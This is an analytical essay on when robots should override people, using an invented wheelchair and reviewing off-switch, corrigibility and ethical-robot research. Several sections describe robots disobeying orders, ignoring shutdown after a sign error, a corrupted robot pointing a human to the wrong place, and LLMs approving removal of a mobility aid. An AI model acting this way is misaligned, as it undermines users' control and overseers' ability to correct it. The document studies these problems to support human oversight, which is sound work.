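In an invented example, users of the hypothetical wheelchair give 10,000 commands near an edge, and 20 of them are dangerous. The chair's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 98%, so it stops 19 of the 20 dangerous commands but also 2% of the 9,980 safe ones, or about 200. Even with 98% specificity, only about 9% of its overrides are right, because there are 499 safe commands for every dangerous one.

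A chair that is usually wrong when it stops may still be worth having, much like a smoke alarm that mostly detects burnt toast. If H is 100 and C is 1, perhaps because the user can cancel a wrongful stop in a second or two, the overrides prevent 1,900 units of harm and cause about 200. If C is 20, perhaps because each wrongful stop strands her until a stranger helps, they cause about 4,000, and she would be better off with a chair that always obeyed. The harm caused equals the harm prevented when C is about 9.5. This dependence on C is one reason the specification lets a competent adult cancel a stop with her joystick.

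The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of H to C matters. The chair makes about 10.5 wrongful stops for each fall it prevents, so the evaluator can ask users whether they would accept that many to avoid one fall. Most people would find this easier to answer than a question about units of harm.

An override can pass the test and still be worse than another design. Suppose a vibrating joystick would prevent 12 of the 20 falls and each false warning did 0.2 units of harm (both figures are invented). With about 200 false warnings, its net benefit would be about 1,160. If C were 5, the override would pass the test, but its net benefit would be only about 900.

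The assumption that people drive equally carefully also needs checking. If users relied on the chair and looked less carefully, they would give more dangerous commands, some of which the chair would miss. At C = 1, the number of dangerous commands would have to rise from 20 to about 360 before the feature did more harm than good, which seems unlikely. At C = 9, a rise to just over 40 would be enough.

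### Unequal errors and the choice of threshold

Software that learns when to stop usually does so by minimising a penalty for its mistakes. The ETHICBOTS project pointed out that training that penalises all mistakes equally ignores the moral differences between them. In the invented example, a chair that never stopped would make 20 mistakes in 10,000 commands (99.8% accuracy), while the chair with the override makes about 200 (98%). Training with equal penalties would therefore favour the chair that never stops, even though it lets all 20 falls happen.

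Designers can reduce this problem by setting the penalty for a missed override at H and for a wrongful one at C. But mistakes of the same kind can differ in severity. A missed override at a staircase is much worse than one at a low kerb, and a wrongful stop on a level crossing could kill the user. The penalties should reflect such differences wherever the sensors can detect them.

Designers also have to choose how readily the chair stops. Its software might give each situation a danger score and stop the chair whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the dangerous commands but also more of the safe ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every threshold.

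The table shows three points on an invented ROC curve, again assuming 20 dangerous commands in 10,000 and H = 100. The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm caused by wrongful overrides.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right overrides | Wrongful overrides | Net benefit at C = 1 | Net benefit at C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 90% | 19.8 | 998 | 982 | −17,980 |
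| Middle | 95% | 98% | 19 | About 200 | About 1,700 | About −2,090 |
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 16 | About 20 | About 1,580 | About 1,200 |

At C = 20, the override authority fails the test at the middle threshold but passes at the high one. Before rejecting an override authority that fails, evaluators should therefore ask whether the designers could set a different threshold.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate is greater than (1 − p)C / pH, which is about 5 when C = 1. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 15 percentage points of sensitivity and 1.8 points of false alarms, a ratio of about 8, so it is worthwhile. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 4 points of sensitivity and 8 points of false alarms, a ratio of 0.5, so it is not. The ROC curve shows which combinations of errors are possible,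 but it does not include p, H or C, so people still have to decide which combination they want.

### The Off-Switch Game: when the robot should ask

A robot can also ask the person before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a robot has reason to do this. In its model, the robot can act at once and prevent the person from stopping it, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to her, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims only to do what is best for her.

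A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad. They measure the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

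where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that she allows the action.

In the invented wheelchair example, the action is holding the user at an edge, which has about a 9% chance of preventing a harm of 100 and a 91% chance of causing a harm of C. If C = 20, always holding her is worth 9 − 18.2 = −9.2 per stop, and always letting her go is worth 0. If the chair instead shows her the drop and asks whether to go on, and she always chooses correctly, each stop is worth 9. Asking can therefore make the authority to hold her worthwhile even when holding her without asking would do more harm than good.

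People make mistakes, so suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether or not the drop is dangerous. At C = 20, asking is still better than letting her go if e is below about 33%. At C = 1, holding her is worth about 8.1, so asking is better than holding only if e is below about 9%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly expresses the value of asking as the gains from rational choices minus the losses from irrational ones.

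Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's choice responds to what is good for her. A correction is a choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and she chooses well than when it is confident and she chooses almost at random.

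Their example of someone who chooses badly is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Showing him an off switch would be irresponsible, because he could not judge whether the car was driving badly. They add that this argument clearly does not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Wheelchair designers should therefore not treat a tremor or a slow response as evidence of poor judgement.

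A robot made as uncertain as possible would ask for confirmation too often to be useful. A wheelchair that asked at every crack in the pavement would let its user correct it safely, but it would be maddening to use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value more when it had more actions to choose from.

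The model covers a single decision in which the person's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### When disobedience helps, and when it backfires

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives many orders from the same person. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, which for a wheelchair might include speed and comfort. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an action of value Q is proportional to e^(Q/β), so a higher β means more mistakes.

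Milli and colleagues define the "autonomy advantage" as how much more value a robot produces, on average, by using its own judgement instead of following a person's orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that the advantage is never negative if the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of her past orders. If she ever makes mistakes, the best robot will sometimes disobey her.

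This works because a person's past orders are better evidence of what they want than a single slip. Suppose a wheelchair user has approached the same kerb squarely 200 times, and then a tremor pushes the joystick to one side. A chair that straightened its path would override her command but probably do what she wanted. In the simulations, people who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but the robot took longer to help them because it learned less from each order.

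The result can reverse if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a wheelchair user can reach the shop over a kerb or by a ramp, and the chair's software considers only risk and time. It scores the kerb at −7 and the ramp at −4 (invented numbers), so it overrides her when she chooses the kerb. But the ramp passes a yard with a dog that terrifies her, which makes it 5 points worse, or −9. The software calculates that the override gains 3 points, but it leaves her 2 points worse off. Collecting more of her commands would not correct the omission, because the software treats each trip over the kerb as a mistake or a taste for risk.

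In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that ignored relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters to users should therefore include it.

The robot can also be wrong about how often the person slips. This can change the decisions of the theoretically best robot, which combines her orders with prior assumptions about what she wants. It does not affect the decisions of a simpler robot that chooses the weights under which her orders would have been most likely. For that robot, an error in β multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

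Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the simpler robot to detect missing features. It obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it received. Normally, some set of weights will make a single order the best choice. If the robot often cannot find such weights, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

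Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err towards obedience for now. This seems sensible for a wheelchair, though their evidence comes only from simulated people whose preferences never change. A real user whose chair keeps stopping her at kerbs may give up trying to cross them. The software could then wrongly infer that she dislikes kerbs, when she only dislikes being stopped.

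### Later replies and extensions

Both models assume that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that building such a robot is a difficult unsolved problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the Off-Switch Game, a robot learns a person's goals while helping her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming mistake, such as a wrong sign in the software's representation of those goals, can make the robot ignore a command to shut down. A wheelchair should therefore have a power switch that works even when the software that decides about overrides is faulty.

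The Off-Switch Game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files but does not know which of two operating systems the user has. She knows the system but cannot tell which one the code suits. The payoffs are as follows, and not running the code is worth 0:

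| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 7/4. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

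A wheelchair and its user can also have different information. The chair may detect a deep drop hidden under leaves, while the user may know that a friend is waiting below to steady her. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. This supports showing the user how deep the drop is and then letting her decide. But they also prove that partial communication can make an assistant ask less often, so a better display does not guarantee that the chair will defer to her more.

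*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what they have observed. A wheelchair's drop sensors cannot detect whether the user has noticed a drop, so the wheelchair would often fail the second condition.

Asking can also take people away from other work. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the Off-Switch Game depend on the assumption that asking for human feedback has no downside. In a care home it does, because a carer who comes to release one resident has to leave another. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight.

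*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests robots that learn from people's stated preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each robot received 30 preferences, some of them mistaken, and then chose whether to act, do nothing or ask. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes asked, while a robot that relied on a single best estimate of what the person wanted never did. An evaluator should therefore check whether the chair's software reports how uncertain it is, and whether that uncertainty affects what the chair does.

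### What the sum leaves out

The override inequality can justify treating people in ways they have a right to refuse. In the invented example with C = 1, it favours holding a competent adult if she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, even when she can see the drop and insists on continuing. She is entitled to take that risk because it falls mainly on her.

A utilitarian might reply that C should include the indignity of losing control over one's own movements. That would improve the estimate, but a large enough H would still outweigh any finite C, so a designer who wanted to keep the override could justify it by assuming a worse fall.

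One alternative is to rank values strictly, so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach to making AI systems accept being shut down. An evaluator could similarly require that a competent adult be able to cancel a stop, and use the sum only to compare designs that meet this requirement. But if freedom of movement always came first, the chair could not even slow down for half a second to prevent a serious injury. The ranking should therefore put her final decision first, but not her freedom to move at every moment.

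The sum also leaves out consent. If p, H and C are the same, the result is the same for a user who chose the override as for one who could get no chair without it. The sum also does not account for whether the chair gives its user a reason for stopping her, and she cannot learn from an average over 10,000 commands why it stopped her at a particular kerb. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that enabling a machine to refuse is meaningless unless it can give considered reasons for its refusal.

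An average can also hide who bears the errors. With the same invented error rates and H = 100, the override breaks even at a C of about 0.95 for a skilled driver who gives only 2 dangerous commands in 10,000, and at about 48 for a novice who gives 100. At C = 1, the feature slightly harms the skilled driver and greatly helps the novice, so the makers should let users choose their own settings. When the chair stops to protect a bystander, the bystander benefits but the driver bears any wrongful stop, and the bystander's safety does not compensate her for it.

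Finally, the estimates may be too uncertain to support a decision. If the makers had observed 20 dangerous commands in 10,000, a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from about 12 to 31. That alone would put the break-even value of C between about 6 and 15. If H could be as low as 50 or as high as 200, the range would widen to about 3 to 29. An evaluator who thought C was about 10 could not tell whether the override did more good than harm.

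H is especially hard to estimate because a few terrible falls can account for most of the average. If 99 falls out of 100 did 10 units of harm each and the other did 9,010, H would be 100, and 90% of it would come from one fall. A small trial might include no such fall, and the estimate of H would then be only 10. C is hard to estimate because the makers don't experience the wrongful stops themselves and may underestimate how bad they are. The fiftieth needless stop may also do more harm than the first if the user has begun to avoid going out.

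H and C may not belong on a single scale. Benavoli and colleagues consider people with several competing values that they cannot combine into one number. A robot can be sure that one option is better for them only if it dominates the other, for example by being at least as good on every value and better on at least one. An override that reduces both falls and delays meets this condition, but one that prevents falls by restricting movement does not. Makers of the second kind of override should publish both effects separately so that users can see what they would be giving up.

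## Testing the robot before people depend on it

The makers of the hypothetical wheelchair have only guessed its sensitivity and specificity. Before anyone relies on the chair, the makers have to measure both and find out what happens when a real user disagrees with it. Engineers have four main ways of doing this, and they usually start with the cheapest and safest.

| Method | What it can show about the wheelchair | What it cannot show |
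|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The software never blocks a competent adult's countermand, whatever the sensors report | Whether the sensors detect a wet step |
| Simulation | How the chair behaves at thousands of drops, including some too dangerous to stage | How it behaves where the real world differs from the simulated one |
| Laboratory trials | How often the real chair stops at real drops, and how often it stops for nothing | Whether its users will drive and object as the testers do |
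| Trials with people | Whether users notice a stop, understand it and countermand it when they should | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large |

### The ethical layer

The Bristol Robotics Laboratory has published unusually detailed tests of robots that override people, although other robots played the people. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe an "ethical layer", a separate piece of software that checks what a robot is about to do. It works in four steps:

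1. It lists actions the robot could take, including some that the robot's ordinary software did not propose.
2. It simulates each action to predict where the robot and the human would end up.
3. It scores each outcome against a set of rules, and it can then block the planned action or replace it.
4. It explains the choice to the people nearby. Vanderelst and Winfield proposed this step but did not build it for their experiments.

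In the experiments, the robot and the "human" moved around an arena with two marked places, one of which could be dangerous. While the human was walking, the robot could go to either place or to one of three points on the human's expected path. If an action would leave the robot or the human d metres from the dangerous place, the layer gave that outcome a score of

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

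The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and almost 1 at a metre. The layer treated the human as safe only if the human's score was above 0.75, which means more than about 36 centimetres away. If the human was in danger or had given an order, the layer ignored the robot's safety. Otherwise it added the two scores. It intervened only if the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

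That last number works much like the threshold at which the wheelchair stops, so an evaluator should ask how the designers chose it.

The score also depends only on distance from danger. Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) reports what the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought of an earlier version of the robot. She thought it could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, but that this was a much weaker claim than saying it could choose the right action all things considered. A wheelchair with this scoring rule would treat its user's wish to go down a kerb only as a danger to her. Its designers would have to add a way to record that she had seen the kerb and insisted on going down it.

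### Formal verification

Ordinary testing checks a program in some of the situations it might encounter. Model checking, a common kind of formal verification, examines every situation that a model of the program can reach. It either proves that a stated property always holds or finds a case where it fails.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to the "consequence engine", a forerunner of the ethical layer. The engine was meant to stop people from falling into a hole, even if the robot had to collide with them. For one check, they gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, in which the human or the robot fell into the hole or had a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The checker covered them all and proved that the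 engine would select an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same.

Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a world of 25 squares, with one robot, two humans and a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human did not fall if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that human. They could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human who needed help.

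Even the narrower claim was true partly by accident. If both humans had been in danger and within reach, the robot would have had to abandon one of them. That situation never arose because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, where the hole cut it off from one of the humans. A designer who changed that first move might have made the robot more useful but also made the claim false.

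The proof also applied to a new version of the engine, not to the program that had run on real robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verified version replaced the original numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who suffered it. Evaluators shown a proof should therefore ask whether it covers the software in the product.

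The most basic limit is that the engine reasons only from what its sensors and simulations supply. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. They aim instead to show that it acts for the right reasons. Fisher said similarly in a workshop talk that verification covers what a system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

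A model checker could still help with the wheelchair by proving that no sequence of sensor readings leaves a competent adult without a working countermand, which no number of test drives could establish. It could not prove that the sensors will recognise a step covered in leaves. It would also help much less if the whole system had learned from examples when to stop. Dennis and Fisher (2024) say in *Specifying Agent Ethics* that formal verification of purely learned ethical behaviour may be beyond current methods. The makers could therefore let the chair learn to recognise drops but write the rules for the countermand by hand.

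### Following a rule and having the right rule

A robot can follow its rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong. In an example from Dennis and Fisher's own work, a smart-home program should have evacuated a burning house at night. The program used the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an action may have bad side effects, but a bad effect must never be the means to a good one.

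Dennis and Fisher assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. When it was dark, people could leave the burning house only with the lights on. The program therefore treated the lights as a bad effect used to achieve a good one, so it ruled out the evacuation and left everyone inside.

A proof that the software obeyed the principle of double effect would have succeeded, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Asking the residents to approve the values would probably not have helped, because both numbers look reasonable. Dennis and Fisher point out that many people would have missed the problem. The researchers who built the program could not agree on how to fix it, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to anything.

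If the designers of the hypothetical wheelchair counted being stopped as a small harm, the same rule would forbid the chair to stop anyone at a drop, because stopping the person is the means of preventing the fall.

Dennis and Fisher recommend checking a rule against particular situations where people already agree on the answer. The smart-home test checked whether the program always tried to evacuate during a fire, by day or night. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues ran a similar check for an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its policy put the safety of people first, then animals, then the aircraft, then property. They checked its choice for every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that it would land on an empty road only if there was no empty field.

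A wheelchair maker could write a list of such situations with users and carers. For example, the chair must let a competent adult go down a kerb once she insists, and it must let a resident with dementia turn away from the stairs at any time. If the override rule gives the wrong answer in any of these situations, the maker should change it before testing anything else.

Another method is to compare the robot's choices with those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reports that Anderson and colleagues advocate this as an "ethical Turing test". The test works only where ethicists agree. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 22 ethics experts whether it was acceptable to deceive an older adult sorting pills or a child playing a board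 game. They told the experts which ethical theory to apply, but 22% of the answers about the pills and 38% about the game were still "uncertain".

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no settled way to validate ethical robots objectively. Many researchers count their robot as a success if it resolves a chosen dilemma in a particular way. An evaluator learns little about ordinary use from such a test, because a robotic wheelchair will encounter kerbs far more often than the kind of dilemma philosophers discuss.

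### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers safely repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like. They can send a simulated wheelchair towards a platform edge in rain, at dusk and with a failing sensor. Simulation is very useful for finding failures, but much less useful for estimating how often they will happen.

Dennis and colleagues used a model of the consequence engine to calculate how often each of two humans would fall into a hole. One never fell, and the other fell in about 72% of cases. Trials with real robots had given quite different results. They attribute the difference mainly to the model's cruder world, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. The simulated humans also moved at random moments, while the robots that played humans in the laboratory headed steadily for the hole.

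Engineers can test whether a simulation is good enough by using it to predict laboratory results before anyone runs the trials. If the simulation predicts that the wheelchair will stop at 95 of 100 test drops and the real wheelchair stops at 80, they should not trust its predictions for a railway platform. Accurate predictions would still not show that the simulated user behaves like a real one, because a program that always pushes the joystick forward again after two seconds will never panic or give up, as a real person might.

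### The rescue experiments

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) first tried the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. They gave one e-puck, the rescuer, a goal on the far side of a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Another e-puck played a human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it would turn aside to avoid a collision. Twice a second, the rescuer's engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each up to 10 seconds ahead. If the human was about to fall in, the rescuer left its route and blocked the way, which succeeded in every run.

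The team then added a second "human", and placed the two so that the rescuer would detect both dangers at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 | 9% |
| Rescued one | 16 | 48% |
| Rescued neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 complete failures, the robot had time to rescue one of the two humans. It started towards one, switched to the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that both fell. Winfield calls this dithering. He had chosen not to program a rule for deciding whom to save, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide it. That is a respectable reason, but almost any rule that made the robot stick to its first choice would probably have rescued more humans.

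The robot's success with one human did not reveal this problem. Similarly, a wheelchair that passed every test with a single hazard might fail with a drop in front of it and a cyclist behind. Evaluators should therefore test combinations of hazards, especially where two of the robot's rules conflict.

Vanderelst and Winfield tested their ethical layer on Naos, the small humanoid robots that Briggs and Scheutz used. When nobody was in danger and nobody had given an order, the robot avoided the dangerous place. When a human ordered it to go there, it obeyed. When the human walked towards danger, the robot stepped in the way. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to go to one place and then walked towards danger at the other. The robot stopped the human first and then carried out the order.

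This last case is a genuine override, because the robot both delayed an order and blocked the human's path. But the human was played by another robot, whose behaviour was easy to predict. It walked at about 3 centimetres per second and was programmed to stop whenever anything came within half a metre, while the intercepting robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second. A real person could step round the intercepting robot, which is under 60 centimetres tall, or pick it up. Overhead cameras also gave the robots their positions. The experiments therefore showed that the layer could choose a sensible interception, but not that the robot could detect danger on its own or that interception would work on people.

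Vanderelst and Winfield also sent two humans towards two dangerous places. They expected a reasonable robot to help the one closest to danger first. Their robot unexpectedly went to the slower one, who was further from danger, because its ethical layer chose the single action with the best predicted total and did not plan to rescue one person after another. They suggested formal verification as a remedy, but it could have found this behaviour only if somebody had specified that the robot should save the person in most urgent danger.

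### The Dark Side of Ethical Robots

The robots that Sharkey described, one warning its partner and another misleading it, come from *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), which tested how easily someone could corrupt an ethical robot. The test was based on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One Nao robot played a human who had to walk to one of two places on the floor without knowing which was correct. Another Nao had the answer. It could do nothing, walk to either place, or point to either place, and its software was written on the assumption that the human would go wherever it pointed.

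The layer calculated one score for the human and another for the robot. Changing a single line of code determined how it used them:

| Version | Score the robot tried to maximise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Pointed out the right place if the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Competitive | Its own | Went to the right place itself, sometimes blocking the human |
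| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong place if the human was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from this. It also did nothing in half of the test cases, so a short test might have missed the problem.

In the 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield still supported ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use. By the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, about users or technicians who change the settings, and most of all about hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons by altering a few rules.

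Vanderelst and Winfield accept that a hacker can also make an ordinary car dangerous, but argue that this is harder than corrupting an explicitly ethical robot, whose behaviour is concentrated in a small number of rules. That seems right for robots with a layer like theirs, but the argument is weaker against the invented wheelchair, which is only allowed to slow and stop. Reversing its rule would make it stop at safe places and keep going at drops, which is dangerous, but it could not chase anybody. Limiting what an override can physically do therefore protects against tampering as well as mistakes.

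They also suggest that users should not be able to adjust a robot's ethical settings. For the wheelchair, this would take away the competent adult's right to turn the feature off, leaving the manufacturer in charge of her movements. A better rule would let her choose only among settings that the makers have tested.

Nallur warns that a typing error in the scoring code could also reverse a robot's priorities. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Before releasing each update, the makers should at least rerun the test situations that have agreed answers, including cases where a reversed rule would make the robot do nothing.

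### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the testers run n trials and the chair makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)^n. The testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f if that chance is no more than 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Claim | What the testers have to try | Trials needed with no failures |
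|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 95% | Dangerous commands | 59 |
| Specificity above 98% | Safe commands | 149 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | Any situation where the failure could happen | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below f takes about 3/f trials without a failure. The published robot experiments were demonstrations, were not presented as measurements of reliability, and had far too few runs to serve as such. Vanderelst and Winfield show five runs of their first experiment, and five successes out of five support a success rate above only 55% at the same confidence level. The shell game had three runs of each case, which support a rate above 37%.

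A good chair can easily fail such a strict test. One with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one failure, but they then need 93 trials to support a sensitivity above 95%. They have to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before they start. If they instead repeated the 59-trial test up to ten times until the chair passed, a chair with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would have about a 39% chance of passing.

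These figures, like Hoeffding's inequality, assume that the trials are independent and represent the situations the chair will meet in use. Suppose testers use six kerbs and drive at each about ten times. If the chair always behaves the same way at the same kerb, they have in effect run only six trials, which are enough to support a claim that sensitivity is above about 61%, but no higher. Testers also tend to choose clean, well-lit edges near the laboratory, which are not representative.

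Waiting for dangerous commands to happen naturally would be more representative but very slow. At the invented rate of 20 dangerous commands in 10,000, testers would need about 29,500 commands near an edge to see 59 dangerous ones. They will therefore have to stage most of the dangerous trials, and should base the locations, weather and driving styles on records of real journeys. If the makers want to make the same claim about a group that needs its own error rates, such as users with a tremor, they need a separate 59 trials for that group.

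A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 commands may still be too high. A user who gives 20 commands a day near an edge could have a failure about every 50 days. That might be acceptable if the failure is a needless half-second pause, but not if the chair won't move again.

### People who defer to faulty robots

A countermand protects people only if they use it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but went to the wrong room first for half of them. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed its direction instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had seen it go to the wrong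 room a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave by the door they knew.

The participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, or that someone had programmed the robot for fires, so the experiment does not show that everyone would follow a lost robot in a real fire. But wheelchair users could easily make similar assumptions about a product that a health service gave them. If the researchers had relied on their earlier experiments in a virtual building, they would have concluded nearly the opposite, that people stop trusting a robot after it makes a mistake.

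Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap between what people think of a robot and what they do in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*. Their 40 participants met a home robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. Either way, it then made strange requests, such as to pour orange juice on a plant. Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they did as it asked. Whether they could undo the result mattered more.

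Questionnaires are poor evidence that users will resist a wrongful override. A wheelchair user who says she would ignore an unnecessary stop may still wait at the kerb for a minute, wondering what the chair has detected that she hasn't.

### Testing the stop button with real users

An engineer can test a stop button's circuit by pressing the button a thousand times and showing that the motor cuts out each time. But a user faces problems that the engineer who designed the button does not. She has to realise that something is wrong, believe that she is entitled to interfere, remember the control, reach it and operate it in time. She may have a tremor or be frightened, and her only good hand may already be on the joystick.

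The same applies to the gesture that cancels the wheelchair's stop. Testers should recruit people who had no part in the design, give them only the training that customers will get, and return some weeks later, when they have had time to forget it. Some of the trials should then go wrong on purpose:

- The chair stops at a dark rug, and the testers record whether the user continues and how long she takes.
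- The chair stops at a real ledge, padded and only a few centimetres high, and the testers record whether she insists without looking.
- The chair keeps rolling after she has released the joystick, and the testers record whether she finds the power switch.

Participants cannot know in advance which events are staged, so they should consent to some surprises, and an attendant should be able to stop the chair at any moment. Residents with dementia may be unable to consent, so the testers could concentrate on their carers, for instance by calling one at three in the morning to time how long she takes to release the chair.

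The results can be used in the earlier calculation. With the invented figures and a mild harm from each wrongful stop, asking the user was better than holding her only if she chose wrongly less than about 9% of the time. If 32 users each faced one staged stop and all chose correctly, that would support an error rate below 9%. They must be 32 different people, because 32 successes by one skilled driver would not show how often other users choose wrongly.

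Users who have had many needless stops may cancel every stop automatically, including the right ones, so a high rate of cancelled stops does not by itself show success. Testers therefore need trials where the robot stops needlessly, as at a rug, and trials where it is right to stop, as at a ledge, and should compare how each user responds in the two.

### Robots run by language models

Some newer robots use a language model, or a vision-language model that also interprets images, to turn spoken requests into actions. These models have no short list of rules for a model checker to examine, so evaluators rely heavily on tests.

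In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked well-known language models whether various tasks were acceptable or feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one seriously harmful task, and the models overwhelmingly approved of a robot taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair. The test collected only written answers, but a model that approves of this task would be a poor safeguard against an order to do it.

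*SafeAgentBench*, which Yin, Pang and colleagues published in 2024 and later revised, has 750 household tasks in a simulated home, some hazardous and others safe for comparison. In the revised results, the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. If a refusal counts as an override, this is a sensitivity of 10%. Including safe tasks is good practice because it exposes a robot that refuses everything.

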